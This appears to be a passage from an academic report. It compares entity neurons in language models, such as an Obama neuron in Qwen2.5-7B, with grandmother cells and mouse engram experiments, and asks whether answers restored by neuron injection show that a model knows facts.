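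A calculation by Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues, in *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe*, puts numbers on this. Let $a$ be the share of all the things a person can recognise that make a given neuron respond. If the neuron responds to $s$ of $S$ pictures, and all values of $a$ were equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives the probability density

$$f(a \mid s) = (S+1)\binom{S}{s}\,a^{s}(1-a)^{S-s}.$$

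Suppose a neuron responds to one thing in 10,000. If researchers show it 100 pictures, the chance that it responds to exactly one is about 1%. For a neuron that responds to one thing in 100, the chance is 37%. Researchers who find many responsive cells with so few pictures have therefore either been very lucky or found cells that also respond to many other things.

Waydo's team applied a version of this formula to 1,425 units from 34 sessions. Their best estimate of $a$ was 0.54%, and the most likely value was 0.23%. With about a billion neurons in the medial temporal lobes, these values imply that two to five million respond to a typical picture. If an adult recognises 10,000 to 30,000 kinds of object, a neuron with $a$ = 0.54% responds to roughly 50 to 150 of them. Discover (2009) reports lower estimates from Quian Quiroga and colleagues: about one million neurons per image and a few dozen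 images per neuron.

If such a neuron responds to 0.54% of things and a patient in the hospital sees 88 pictures, the chance that it responds to at least one is 1 − 0.9946⁸⁸, or 38%. In about four-fifths of those cases it responds to exactly one picture, so it would look like a grandmother cell.

These estimates are rough. Waydo and colleagues regard them as upper bounds, because many neurons near the electrodes stay silent and the patients saw pictures of familiar things. Their model also predicts about 16 responsive units in a typical session, twice as many as the researchers found. Of the eight units in the 2005 paper that responded consistently to two individuals, six were multi-units, so the two responses may have come from different neurons.

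In Qwen2.5-7B, a researcher could give the model 10,000 names and count, rather than estimate, how many neurons respond to "Obama" and how many names the Obama neuron responds to. Yona and colleagues list the top neuron for each entity, which gives neither count.

### The case for grandmother cells

The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers revived the hypothesis in 2009. According to Plaut and McClelland's *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain*, he argues that highly selective neurons support localist theories, in which each unit stands for one thing. In the rival distributed theories, only a pattern across many units stands for anything.

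A localist unit can respond weakly to things other than the one it represents. In a localist model of reading, the unit for "dog" may become slightly active at "dot", although only "dog" activates it fully. Similarly, a neuron that fires strongly for Oprah Winfrey and weakly for Whoopi Goldberg could still be an Oprah Winfrey cell. The calculation by Waydo and colleagues can't rule this out, because it treats a response of two spikes the same as a response of ten.

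The 0.54% estimate also assumes that all the neurons are equally selective. In *Grandmother cells and the storage capacity of the human brain*, Collins and Jin reanalysed the 2005 results without this assumption and inferred two populations of cells. A minority of neurons could be much more selective than the 0.54% average. But they also argue that grandmother cells could only work alongside cells that represent the input in a distributed way.

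Plaut and McClelland reply that Bowers views distributed representations too narrowly. If a distributed code can include some highly selective cells, finding such cells does not favour either theory. *The Value of Failure in Science*, a history of the grandmother cell hypothesis, adds that showing that grandmother cells could exist is weak evidence that they do.

The extreme version is almost certainly false. The milder one could be true of some cells, and we could test it by comparing a cell's response to the person who activates it most with its responses to everything else that activates it. The Aniston neuron responded the next day to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in *Friends*. Such neurons, now called concept cells, often respond to things that a person associates with each other, whereas when one of the model's entity neurons worked for two entries, their names usually ended in the same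 word.

Human recordings published in 2025 leave the question open. *Neuronal allocation and sparse coding of episodic memories in the human hippocampus* tested whether people recognised items they had seen before. If a few neurons respond strongly to each remembered item, most spike counts should be ordinary and a few very high. The study found this pattern only in the hippocampus, and only for remembered items if firing had risen from a low level when they first appeared. *Distributed Temporal Coding of Visual Memory Categories in Human Hippocampal Neurons* analysed 721 neurons from 24 people and found that the coding of five picture categories was spread across groups of neurons. The results are compatible because the second study looked at categories that each cover many pictures, rather than at single remembered items.

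All of this evidence comes from recordings, which show when a cell fires, as the spelling tests do for entity neurons. Nobody activated the Aniston neuron to see whether the patient would think of Aniston. Quian Quiroga's team notes that people who have lost parts of the medial temporal lobe on both sides can generally still perceive pictures normally, so these cells probably matter more for memory than for seeing.

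### Switching on a fear memory

In mice, researchers can intervene on neurons directly. An engram is the physical trace of a memory, and in *Optogenetic stimulation of a hippocampal engram activates fear memory recall* (2012), Liu, Ramirez and colleagues tried to activate one with light. They used mice whose recently active neurons make a light-sensitive protein, but only while the mice are off the drug doxycycline. Blue light makes the neurons containing this protein fire.

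1. For five days, mice on doxycycline got used to box A, with the light sometimes on. They hardly ever froze, which is how mice show fear.
2. The researchers stopped the drug for two days and then gave the mice electric shocks in box B. Active cells in the dentate gyrus, part of the hippocampus, made the protein and were now tagged.
3. The mice went back on the drug and returned to box A, where the researchers switched the light on for three minutes at a time.

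| Group | Mice | Freezing in box A with the light on |
|---|---|---|
| Shocked in box B | 12 | about 15% |
| Same, but off the drug for only one day | 5 | about 25% |
| Shocked in box B, with light to both sides of the brain | 6 | about 35% |
| Tagged in box B without a shock | 12 | no increase |
| Shocked, but with a tag that does not respond to light | 12 | no increase |
| Tagged in box C, then shocked in box B | 5 | no increase |

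Mice that return to the place where they were shocked typically freeze about 60% of the time, so the light restored only part of the behaviour. Shortening the time off the drug probably helped because fewer unrelated cells were tagged.

The last row corresponds to the wrong-cell control in the injection experiment. The mice in that row had learned to fear box B, but the light activated cells for box C, and the mice did not freeze. Liu and colleagues infer that the tagged cells represent a place, and that the link to the shock forms in the amygdala, another brain region. On this account the cells give access to a fear memory that also depends on other regions, much as Yona and colleagues think an entity neuron gives access to facts held in later layers.

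### Available and accessible memories

Liu's mice could have recalled the shock without any light if someone had put them back in box B. The experiment shows a new way to trigger a memory that an ordinary cue could already trigger.

In 1966 the psychologists Endel Tulving and Zena Pearlstone distinguished between words that are available, meaning still in memory, and words that are accessible, meaning they can be recalled with the cues at hand. They had high-school students study lists of up to 48 words arranged in categories, then write down as many as they could. Students who saw the category names during the test remembered more. Many words that the other students failed to recall must therefore have still been in memory, so failing to recall a word doesn't show that it has been lost.

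Knight, in *Researchers find lost memories*, describes a 2015 MIT experiment on amnesia that addressed the same question, led by Tomás Ryan, Dheeraj Roy and Michele Pignatelli. Ryan's team tagged cells during fear learning much as Liu's team had. Immediately afterwards, they gave some mice anisomycin, a drug that blocks protein production and prevents new memories from stabilising, and gave the others salt water.

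A day later, in the box where they had been shocked, the drugged mice froze much less than the others. On the second day, the researchers put both groups in a different box and switched on the light. Both groups froze, and the amount did not differ between them. On the third day, the drugged mice were still amnesic in the original box without the light.

In another control, the researchers disrupted activity in a different part of the hippocampus during the shocks, so that the mice never formed the memory properly. Light did not make these mice freeze later. The freezing therefore depends on the mouse having learned something, not just on the tagged cells firing.

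In the drugged mice, the tagged cells lacked the strengthened connections that learning normally produces, but they were still connected to tagged cells in other regions. In *Where is the engram*, Ryan concludes that changes in connection strength can make a memory easier or harder to reach without destroying it. The memory may be stored in the pattern of connections.

A related test suggests that these cells do more than trigger fear. The researchers tagged cells while mice were in a harmless box, gave the drug, and later shocked the mice while activating those cells with light. The mice afterwards froze in the harmless box but not in another one, whereas cells that only triggered fear would not have linked it to a particular place.

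*Engram cell vulnerability in neurodegeneration*, a 2026 review, argues that light also changes the activity of untagged neurons nearby, so selective activation can't fully explain the benefits of such treatments. This is a serious problem for studies in which repeated stimulation improves memory in general, but less serious for the freezing experiments, because mice tagged without a shock received the same light and did not freeze.

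The result also occurs without the drug. Mice naturally forget much of what they learn in infancy. In *Immune activation state modulates infant engram expression across development*, researchers tagged cells in 17-day-old mice during fear learning and activated those cells on day 63. The mice froze, while mice that had not been shocked in infancy did not.

### What an amnesic model would look like

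The drugged mice provide evidence about storage that the injection experiment cannot, because the ordinary cue had largely failed.

| Case | Ordinary cue | Light or injection |
|---|---|---|
| Mice given salt water | strong recall | recall |
| Mice given anisomycin | weak recall | recall |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 109 questions | correct answer | correct answer for 69 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 153 questions | no correct answer | not reported |

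The 109 questions are like the mice given salt water, because the answers were both available and accessible. The other 153 are only partly like the drugged mice, because the model may never have learned some of those answers, whereas Ryan's team knew what their mice had experienced.

Researchers could avoid this problem by making a model amnesic. They could choose questions about Obama that Qwen2.5-7B answers correctly, train it until it no longer answers them when prompted with his name, and then inject neuron 10,941 at the placeholder. If the answers returned, the training had blocked access to facts that were still in the weights. A second model, trained from the start on text without those facts, would serve as a control, like the mice that never learned. Injecting the neuron into that model should not produce the answers.

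### "Necessary and sufficient" in neuroscience

Neuroscientists often summarise such experiments by calling a group of cells necessary and sufficient for a behaviour. Motojiro and Motoyuki Yoshihara argued in 2018 that this misuses terms from logic, where A is necessary and sufficient for B only if B occurs exactly when A does. Silencing cells shows what happens without their natural activity, while stimulating them shows what an artificial pattern of activity can cause. Because these are different kinds of activity, the two results together do not show that the behaviour occurs exactly when the cells are active. The Yoshiharas also fear that researchers will dismiss important neurons for failing one of the two tests. They recommend the phrase "indispensable and inducing" instead or, better still, a full description of what the experiment showed.

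Two recent reviews draw stronger conclusions than their evidence supports. *Dentate Gyrus Engrams in Fear and Reward* (2026) describes an experiment in which silencing tagged cells "attenuated fear expression, demonstrating their necessity for memory retrieval". If the cells had been strictly necessary, no fear should have remained. *Optogenetics in neurobiology and neurodegenerative disorders* (2026) treats the ability to activate or inhibit groups of neurons as direct evidence that they "encode specific memories", which infers what the neurons represent from the effects of controlling them.

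Alex Gomez-Marin made a broader criticism in 2017, arguing that interventions show which cells a behaviour depends on, but that identifying those cells does not explain how the behaviour comes about or what it is for. In his view, neuroscientists who treat "necessary and sufficient" as the gold standard settle for too little understanding.

The criticized researchers have good replies, and many of them say explicitly that they use the words in a limited sense. Liu and colleagues put "sufficiency" in quotation marks and state that their result does not show the engram is necessary, because other parts of the hippocampus may be able to trigger the same fear memory. They cite earlier work in which mice formed and retrieved such memories without the dentate gyrus's usual output to the next region. Their claim is correct if "sufficient" means "sufficient in the circumstances", in Mackie's sense.

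They can also reply that their evidence goes beyond control. They chose cells that were active during learning, and Ryan's team found that returning a mouse to the original box reactivated tagged cells in two connected regions more often than chance. The case for calling the cells part of an engram rests on both this natural activity and the effects of stimulation. Gomez-Marin is right that none of this amounts to a theory of memory, but a theory would have to account for these results, and recordings alone could not have produced them.

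Yona and colleagues call their two main experiments "Causal Necessity" and "Causal Sufficiency". In the Yoshiharas' terms, injection shows that an entity neuron can be inducing. Reversing the neuron's sign does not show that it is indispensable, because reversal does more than silence the neuron.

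## Whether a model that gives restored answers knows

Whether Qwen2.5-7B knows who Obama's wife is depends partly on what knowing is, just as whether an amnesic mouse that freezes under blue light remembers the shock depends partly on what remembering is. Philosophers disagree about what knowing is, and a restored answer is strong evidence of knowledge on some of their accounts and almost irrelevant on others.

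### What knowing might require

On the traditional account, a person knows something if it is true, they believe it, and they have good reason to believe it. In 1963 Edmund Gettier showed that these conditions are not enough. In one standard example, someone reads the correct time from a clock that stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. The belief is justified because clocks are usually trustworthy, but it is true only by luck.

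It is hard to say what would justify a model's answer. If its training text counts as a kind of testimony, an ordinary answer about Obama rests on that text and on the name in the prompt. After an injection, nothing in the prompt supports "Michelle" over any other name. If justification depends on what the prompt supports, the answer is less justified after an injection than in an ordinary run.

Crispin Sartwell has argued that knowledge is simply true belief, with no need for justification. A model could meet this standard more easily, but the injection adds little evidence that it does, since ordinary prompting had already shown that the weights link Obama to Michelle. Whether that link is a belief depends on the wider consistency that Herrmann and Levinstein ask for, and two questions per entity are too few to test it.

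Instead of requiring justification, reliabilists count a true belief as knowledge if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. When Qwen2.5-7B is given the name, an acceptable first token is among its top five for only 41.6% of the 262 questions, so answering questions about popular entities is not a reliable process in this model, though answering questions about Obama might be. Philosophers call this the generality problem, because any single answer belongs to many processes, some more reliable than others.

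Injection is a further process with its own reliability, which the published figures don't establish. The 63.3% success rate counts only the best of nine settings for each entity. The average rate across all nine could be anywhere from about 7% (63.3 / 9), if each restored answer appeared at only one setting, to 63.3%, if each appeared at all nine. A reliabilist would judge these two cases very differently.

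Other philosophers consider the knower as a whole. Linda Zagzebski ties knowledge to intellectual virtues such as carefulness, so that the knower deserves credit for reaching the truth. An injected answer is a poor candidate for knowledge on this view, because the experimenter helped produce it. Timothy Williamson treats knowledge as a basic state that we can't break down into belief plus something else. If he is right, there is no set of components of knowledge to look for inside the model, and finding a neuron could explain how the model answers without settling whether it knows.

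### When correct answers are enough

One could reply that these accounts require more of models than we require of each other. Teachers credit pupils with knowing the capital of France because they answer correctly, without examining their brains. Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance" gives this practice a theoretical basis, since it lets us attribute beliefs to a system when treating it as a rational agent predicts its behavior well. On this view, Qwen2.5-7B knows who Obama's wife is if it reliably answers that question and related ones correctly.

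Injection adds almost nothing to such a case, because someone who attributes knowledge based on behaviour has no special interest in a neuron's activity at the time.

It is hard to judge what a model knows from its answers alone, because very different mechanisms can produce the same answers. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, gives the example of a network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs. It might be using the rule that cats have pointy ears or the rule that they have slitted pupils, and the two rules agree on most pictures. A new picture of a dog with slitted pupils would separate them, but even a rule that fits all the network's answers may not be what causes them. The philosopher Martin Davies calls merely fitting a rule in this way conformity to the rule. He contrasts it with explicit knowledge, where a system stores a statement such as "Paris is the capital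 of France" and looks it up when needed.

### Tacit knowledge

Davies proposed in 1990 that a system can also have something in between, which he called tacit knowledge. Nobody could read the rule off the system, but the system has an internal structure that corresponds to the rule and causes the behaviour. Budding's thesis is that language models can have knowledge of this kind. It requires three things:

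- **Semantic description:** the system's inputs and outputs stand for something.
- **Causal systematicity:** inputs that share a pattern of meaning lead to their outputs through a common cause inside the system.
- **Syntactic structure:** those inputs have some internal property in common that makes the system treat them alike. "Syntactic" here refers to physical properties of the system's states and has nothing to do with grammar.

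Models meet the first requirement easily, since words stand for things by convention. The central requirement is causal systematicity. Suppose a small network answers "Paris" whenever a sentence asks where the Eiffel Tower is, however it is worded. The network might have memorised a separate route from each sentence to the answer, or all the sentences might pass through one internal state that leads to "Paris". Both kinds of network give the same answers, but an intervention can distinguish them. Changing the shared state changes every answer about the tower's location, while changing one memorised route changes only one answer.

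Davies also uses this to answer an objection that W. V. Quine raised against Noam Chomsky. Chomsky held that speakers tacitly know the rules of their grammar. Quine asked how anyone could tell which rules guide a speaker, when many different sets fit the same behaviour and the speaker can't state any of them. Davies answers that different sets of rules imply different causes of the behaviour, which experiments can investigate.

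Davies thought that neural networks with distributed representations would fail the third requirement. Such a network represents "coffee" by a pattern spread over many units, and the pattern in "drinking coffee" differs from the one in "a cup of coffee". If the two patterns share no property, nothing ensures that both engage the same cause.

Budding replies that the account does not require an identical property. A language model represents words as vectors, and words with similar meanings get similar vectors. Under the relaxed requirement, inputs with similar meanings need only have similar vectors, because the model will then tend to process them in similar ways.

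Budding cites the ROME edits by Meng and colleagues as evidence that models meet the second requirement. Those edits mostly carried over to reworded prompts and left unrelated facts alone, roughly as one would expect from changing a shared cause. Budding calls the evidence preliminary, notes that edits sometimes fail to spread and sometimes affect other facts, and accepts Hase and colleagues' finding that tracing is a poor guide to where to edit. The relevant cause might span several layers.

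The edits are better evidence for the relaxed third requirement than for the second. ROME changes one layer's response to a name, so its success with rewordings shows that the model represents the name similarly in different sentences. But it is little evidence of whether one cause or many produced the correct answer before the edit, because ROME would have overridden either.

### One state behind many answers

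Entity cells provide evidence from an unedited model, and they produce the kind of loss that is relevant to this account. Gareth Evans, whose work on tacit knowledge Davies developed, imagined a language with only ten names and ten predicates, and therefore a hundred simple sentences. One speaker might have a separate state for understanding each sentence, while another might have one state for each name and each predicate, twenty in all. Both understand the same hundred sentences, but they differ in what they lose when a state is damaged. The first speaker would stop understanding only one sentence, whereas the second, on losing the state for a name, would stop understanding all ten sentences that contain it.

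In the Obama experiment, entities correspond to names, and attributes such as spouse and birthplace correspond to predicates. Reversing the Obama neuron removed most of the model's recall about Obama but barely affected its recall about Trump. This looks much more like losing one name than losing scattered sentences, although the reversal may have disrupted more than the neuron's own contribution.

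The neuron even resembles what Davies thought such networks lacked. Budding illustrates Davies's original requirement with one unit or pattern that is active whenever the input is about the Eiffel Tower. A neuron that is the top match for both "FBI" and "Federal Bureau of Investigation" is close to being such a unit, so some entities may not need Budding's relaxed version of the requirement. Entity cells matter more on Davies's account of knowledge than on any other, because it requires a single state that explains many answers.

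However, it matters which rule that state corresponds to. The Obama neuron could explain why the model treats many different questions as questions about one person. If so, it would be evidence that the model tacitly knows whom the name refers to. Tacit knowledge that Obama is married to Michelle requires a different common cause, one that is active for "Who is the spouse of Obama?" and "Obama is married to" but not for questions about his birthplace. Injecting the neuron did not identify such a cause.

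Some published counts fit this narrower reading. For about 52 of the 131 entities whose neurons passed the ablation filter, the model probably answered neither question correctly even when the prompt named the entity. If those neurons do identify their entities, the model can identify an entity and still fail to give correct facts about it.

The account leads to two unacceptable conclusions if its test for tacit knowledge is a single answer-restoring neuron. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B would each have tacit knowledge of only 5 of the 200 entities, and Qwen2.5-7B might have tacit knowledge of the film *Up* but not of Italy.

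Neither Davies nor Budding requires the common cause to be a single neuron, so a pattern spread over hundreds of neurons would also qualify. The low counts therefore show only that this method rarely finds tacit knowledge in the other models, not that they lack it. This fits Yona and colleagues' description of entity cells as "model-dependent access points".

This reply has a drawback, because a researcher who can choose any pattern after seeing the results will nearly always find one that fits. Evans's example suggests a fairer test. A researcher could use one set of questions to choose the pattern for an entity, remove that pattern, and then ask ten new questions about the entity and ten about a similar one. If the model has tacit knowledge of the first entity, its answers about that entity should get worse together, and its answers about the similar one should not.

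Budding also leaves open whether tacit knowledge counts as knowledge. We usually think that someone who knows that Paris is the capital of France has the concept of a capital and can use the fact for many purposes, such as planning a trip or correcting a friend. But a tacit state might affect only one kind of output, so critics can accept every experimental result and still say that the model has a causal structure rather than knowledge.

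### Concepts, facts and attitudes

In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) prefer to speak of understanding, which they divide into three levels. A model has conceptual understanding when it connects different appearances of the same thing, such as several descriptions of one bridge. It has state-of-the-world understanding when it connects concepts into facts, and principled understanding when it replaces memorised facts with a general procedure that produces them.

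Their main example of a concept is a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet. The feature responded to pictures of the bridge and to descriptions of it in several languages, and it reached its highest values only for that bridge. Amplifying the feature changed what the model wrote. The Obama neuron responds to several spellings and affects the answers, but whether it is specific to Obama has not been tested.

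The amplified model also shows that a feature can control an answer without the model using what it knows about the feature's subject. When a user asked for the highest-calorie food at McDonald's, the model replied, "The Golden Gate Bridge itself," which it would not have said if it had been using what it knew about bridges.

For facts, Beckmann and Queloz describe an idealised MLP in which one neuron represents the Golden Gate Bridge. Its outgoing weights activate features for being in San Francisco, opening in 1937 and being the work of Joseph Strauss. The bundle hypothesis describes write vectors in the same way. If Obama's write vector is such a bundle, the neuron contributes directly to the model's grasp of facts about him. If the vector is only a label, the neuron belongs to the conceptual level and other parts of the model supply the facts. The third level does not apply here, because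 no one could work out whom Obama married from a general principle.

Beckmann and Queloz stress that what models do remains very unlike human understanding, partly because models use parallel mechanisms for the same task. A single entity neuron may be one of several ways a model identifies the same person.

The difference between a concept and a fact is also central to *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025). A system in which the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active might be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Researchers therefore need to identify whole propositions and the system's attitude to them, since a system can believe something, want it or merely suppose it. Finding a neuron for Obama identifies at most one concept, not a proposition about him or the model's attitude to it.

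Chalmers also separates dispositional attitudes from occurrent ones. People believe that Paris is the capital of France even while asleep, so the belief is dispositional. It becomes occurrent when they actively judge it to be true. In a neural network, the weights would encode dispositional attitudes and the activations occurrent ones.

On this scheme, if the model believes that Obama's wife is Michelle, it has that belief before, during and after the experiment, because the weights never change. An injection can only make the belief active, and it may not even do that, since the prompt asks about X. The closest human equivalent might be someone who is asked to suppose that a mystery guest is Obama and then names the guest's wife. A correct answer to a supposition like this can still draw on a real belief.

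Chalmers proposes avoiding the dispute over whether models have minds by defining generalised attitudes that a system could have without a mind. Even a thermostat represents the temperature and has a goal in this sense. He expects some disagreements to be partly about words, because "belief" may cover several states, and a model may have some of them and lack others.

The same is surely true of "knowledge". Ilker Yildirim and the philosopher L. A. Paul introduced the notion of instrumental knowledge, which suits models because a system has it through its ability to perform tasks. They contrast it with worldly knowledge, which depends on a structured model of the world. Qwen2.5-7B has at least some instrumental knowledge about Obama because it can answer questions about him. The injection results don't show whether its later layers contain an organised model of his life or a set of unrelated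 associations, so they can't show that Qwen has worldly knowledge about him.

### The sceptical view

Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, objects to taking such descriptions literally. When someone prompts a model with "The first person to walk on the Moon was", they are asking which words are likely to come next, given how people write. "Neil Armstrong" is a good reply to that question. The model does the same thing when it continues "Twinkle twinkle" with "little star" or says that Frodo Baggins returned to the Shire. Only the people using the model care that the first answer is a fact, the second a line from a rhyme and the third fiction.

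Shanahan allows that a model might know which words follow which, but thinks it is a serious confusion to equate this with knowing facts. For example, someone can know that "little" is likely to follow "Twinkle twinkle", but "twinkle twinkle little" is not a fact that anyone could know.

Interpretability researchers might answer that although models are trained to predict words, training could have produced knowledge as the best means of doing so. Beckmann and Queloz argue along these lines. Shanahan anticipates this reply and accepts that models may develop remarkable internal mechanisms, but he objects that a model on its own cannot check its words against the world or against what other speakers would accept. He is happy to say that a model "stores" or "contains" knowledge, as an encyclopedia does, but nobody literally means that Wikipedia knows where Burundi is.

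For this sceptic, the storage claim can be true without supporting the claim that the model knows anything. Finding the neuron that gives access to an entry is like finding an encyclopedia's index, which doesn't show that the encyclopedia knows what it contains.

Shanahan's claim that a model's mechanisms cannot in themselves be sensitive to truth now looks too strong. Gekhman and colleagues' probe ranked correct answers above plausible wrong ones on questions it had not seen, so the activations must contain something that correlates with correctness. Shanahan could reply that this signal also comes from text and that the model has no means of correcting it. But people also learn most of what they know about Obama from text, and few have checked facts such as whom he married.

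The more durable part of Shanahan's argument is his distinction between the bare model and the larger system around it. He thinks it is at least meaningful to ask whether the larger system has beliefs. An assistant that can search for sources and revise its answer has some of the means of checking that he finds missing in the bare model. The injection experiment has no such means. Yona and colleagues' main results come from a base model that ranks candidates for a single next token, which is the case where his objection is strongest.

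Another sceptical argument, from *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless*, is that a language model's words have no meaning because the model cannot plausibly have the kinds of intention that would give them one. The paper rejects the reply that a model can borrow its meanings by deferring to human speakers, and the reply that they could come entirely from relations among the model's own concepts. If this is right, the token "Michelle" doesn't refer to anyone when the model produces it, so the answer cannot express knowledge of her. The argument still allows readers to acquire true beliefs, and even knowledge, from what a model writes.

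### Using a map and making one

A critic might grant that the neuron represents Obama and that the model uses it. In *Map Users and Mapmakers*, Wu (2026) asks what else follows from this kind of concession. In Wu's example, two systems have the same accurate map of six places and the same procedure for finding routes, so they give identical answers to every possible question about those places. When both then receive reports about a new set of connections, one draws a new map and the other keeps using the old one. Questions about the first map could not have revealed this difference.

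Wu turns this into five kinds of achievement. Each justifies crediting a system with one ability but doesn't settle whether it has others. The last column of the table below applies them to the entity-neuron experiments.

| Achievement | Ability it supports | Evidence from entity neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking a thing across different presentations | Recognising it within the range tested | Some, from spellings, abbreviations and scripts |
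| A working procedure for applying what the system has acquired | Answering new questions of the same kind | Little, with two questions per entity |
| Acquiring new content from full descriptions | Learning by being told | None |
| Acquiring new content from observations | Learning from examples | None |
| Keeping and reusing content | Using it again under similar conditions | Some, because the weights keep it between prompts |

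The row on applying what a system has acquired shows what understanding the mechanism better would add. If researchers know that a system has an accurate map and searches it correctly, they can infer, without testing each one, that it can find routes nobody has asked for. For Obama, they know of a neuron near the start of the process, but they don't know how the later layers get from it to a spouse or a birthplace, so they can't yet infer from the mechanism which other questions the model would answer.

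Wu, like Che and Li, is wary of large edits, because amplifying a feature beyond its normal range does not by itself show that the model has an unrestricted ability to recognise what the feature represents.

Wu adds that every claim about an ability should say which system has it, under what conditions and with what resources. When a program uses a language model to propose solutions to a puzzle, tests them and keeps one that works, the system that solves the puzzle is the program and the model together. The model alone may be unable to solve it. In an injection, the system likewise consists of a model, a recorded activation and an experimenter who picks the setting.

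### Three people who need prompting

Philosophers in the 1960s and 1990s discussed people who give correct answers in doubtful circumstances. Their cases all concern humans, and applying them to injected activations is this report's own argument.

In 1966, Colin Radford described a French Canadian called Jean who insists that he knows no English history. When pressed to take part in a quiz, Jean gets some dates right, including the death of Elizabeth I in 1603, though he thinks he is guessing. He once learned these dates but has forgotten doing so. Radford concluded that Jean knew that Elizabeth died in 1603 even though he did not believe it. Others reply that he believed it without realising, or that he didn't know it.

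If Radford is right, low confidence doesn't rule out knowledge, so a model might know an answer even if it assigns it only a modest probability. But Jean gave one answer to each question. We would be less impressed if he had offered five dates and the quizmaster had accepted the right one, which is closer to how pass@5 works. The quizmaster also just asked the question, without putting it in nine different ways and reporting the best result.

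Robert Audi argued in 1994 that believing something is different from being disposed to believe it. Most people have never considered whether Obama has fewer than fifty daughters. If asked, they would say yes at once, but on Audi's view they would be forming the belief then rather than retrieving it. A correct answer can therefore show a disposition to form a belief rather than a belief already held.

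A model could hardly work out the name "Michelle" from other facts about Obama, so this answer probably depends on a stored link. Many other answers could be either stored or worked out. Audi's distinction also raises the question of whether an intervention reveals a disposition the model already had or creates a new one. A window isn't fragile merely because a stone would break it after someone had scored it with a glass cutter. An injection at α = 1 gives the neuron the value that the name itself produces, so it may well trigger an existing disposition. An injection at α = 200 could instead create one, as scoring the glass does.

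C. B. Martin and Max Deutscher, also writing in 1966, asked when someone who needs prompting still counts as remembering. They allowed for much help, since a person may have to hear most of a story before the event comes back to them. But they required that the original experience left a trace, and that this trace helps to produce the person's present account.

Martin and Deutscher required the trace itself to preserve the structure of what happened, because they saw that not every trace is enough for remembering. Suppose the experience only left someone suggestible, so that they now accept whatever they hear about the event. If they hear the truth, they will repeat it, and their past experience will be one of the causes, but they won't be remembering.

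Yona and colleagues' experiments include an intervention of each kind. In the appendix, an optimiser trained a vector to make the model name a different spouse for Obama. This vector is like a suggestion, because the experimenters chose the answer and built it in. Setting the Obama neuron is like a prompt, because it identifies Obama but not his wife. Both interventions control the answer, but only setting the neuron relies on the model having learned whom Obama married.

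### Whose knowledge an injected answer shows

When an experimenter sets the neuron and the model favours "Michelle", the answer might be evidence of what the model already knew, or only of what the model and the experimenter can produce together.

The best argument that the model knows the answer is that questioners always supply some information. Anyone who asks "Who is the spouse of Barack Obama?" tells the listener whom the question is about, but we don't give the questioner part of the credit for the answer, just as we don't give examiners part of the credit for exam answers. The injection supplies the same information in an unusual way. At α = 1, it uses a value the model itself computed when it read the name, much like jogging people's memories by showing them their own notes.

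However, the experimenter did far more than ask the model a question. They needed prompts that already named Obama to find the neuron, and a list of correct answers to choose its best setting. Someone who didn't know the answer could not have chosen that setting. When the letter X appears in ordinary text, the model gets none of this help, so it could not give the answer on its own.

Each side is right about a different part of the result. The link between Obama and Michelle comes from the model, because nothing the experimenter supplied contained it, but the experimenter identified X as Obama. The answer therefore supports the claim that the model has stored who Obama's wife is, but not the claim that it knew who X was. How reliably the neuron brings out the answer should be credited to both the model and the experimenter until someone repeats the experiment with a setting fixed in advance.

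This division would matter most if injection produced correct answers to some of the 153 questions that the model failed even with the name. That would probably require a strong setting, because at α = 1 the neuron only takes the value it had when the model read the name and failed, so there is little reason to expect a better answer. An answer that appears only at α = 50 could still show that the fact is in the weights, as long as a model trained without the fact doesn't give the same answer when treated the same way. But the model could use that fact only when someone else raised a neuron far beyond its usual level. If a person could name the capital of France only while a surgeon stimulated one of their brain cells, they would have some trace of the fact, but most of us would hesitate to say that they knew it.
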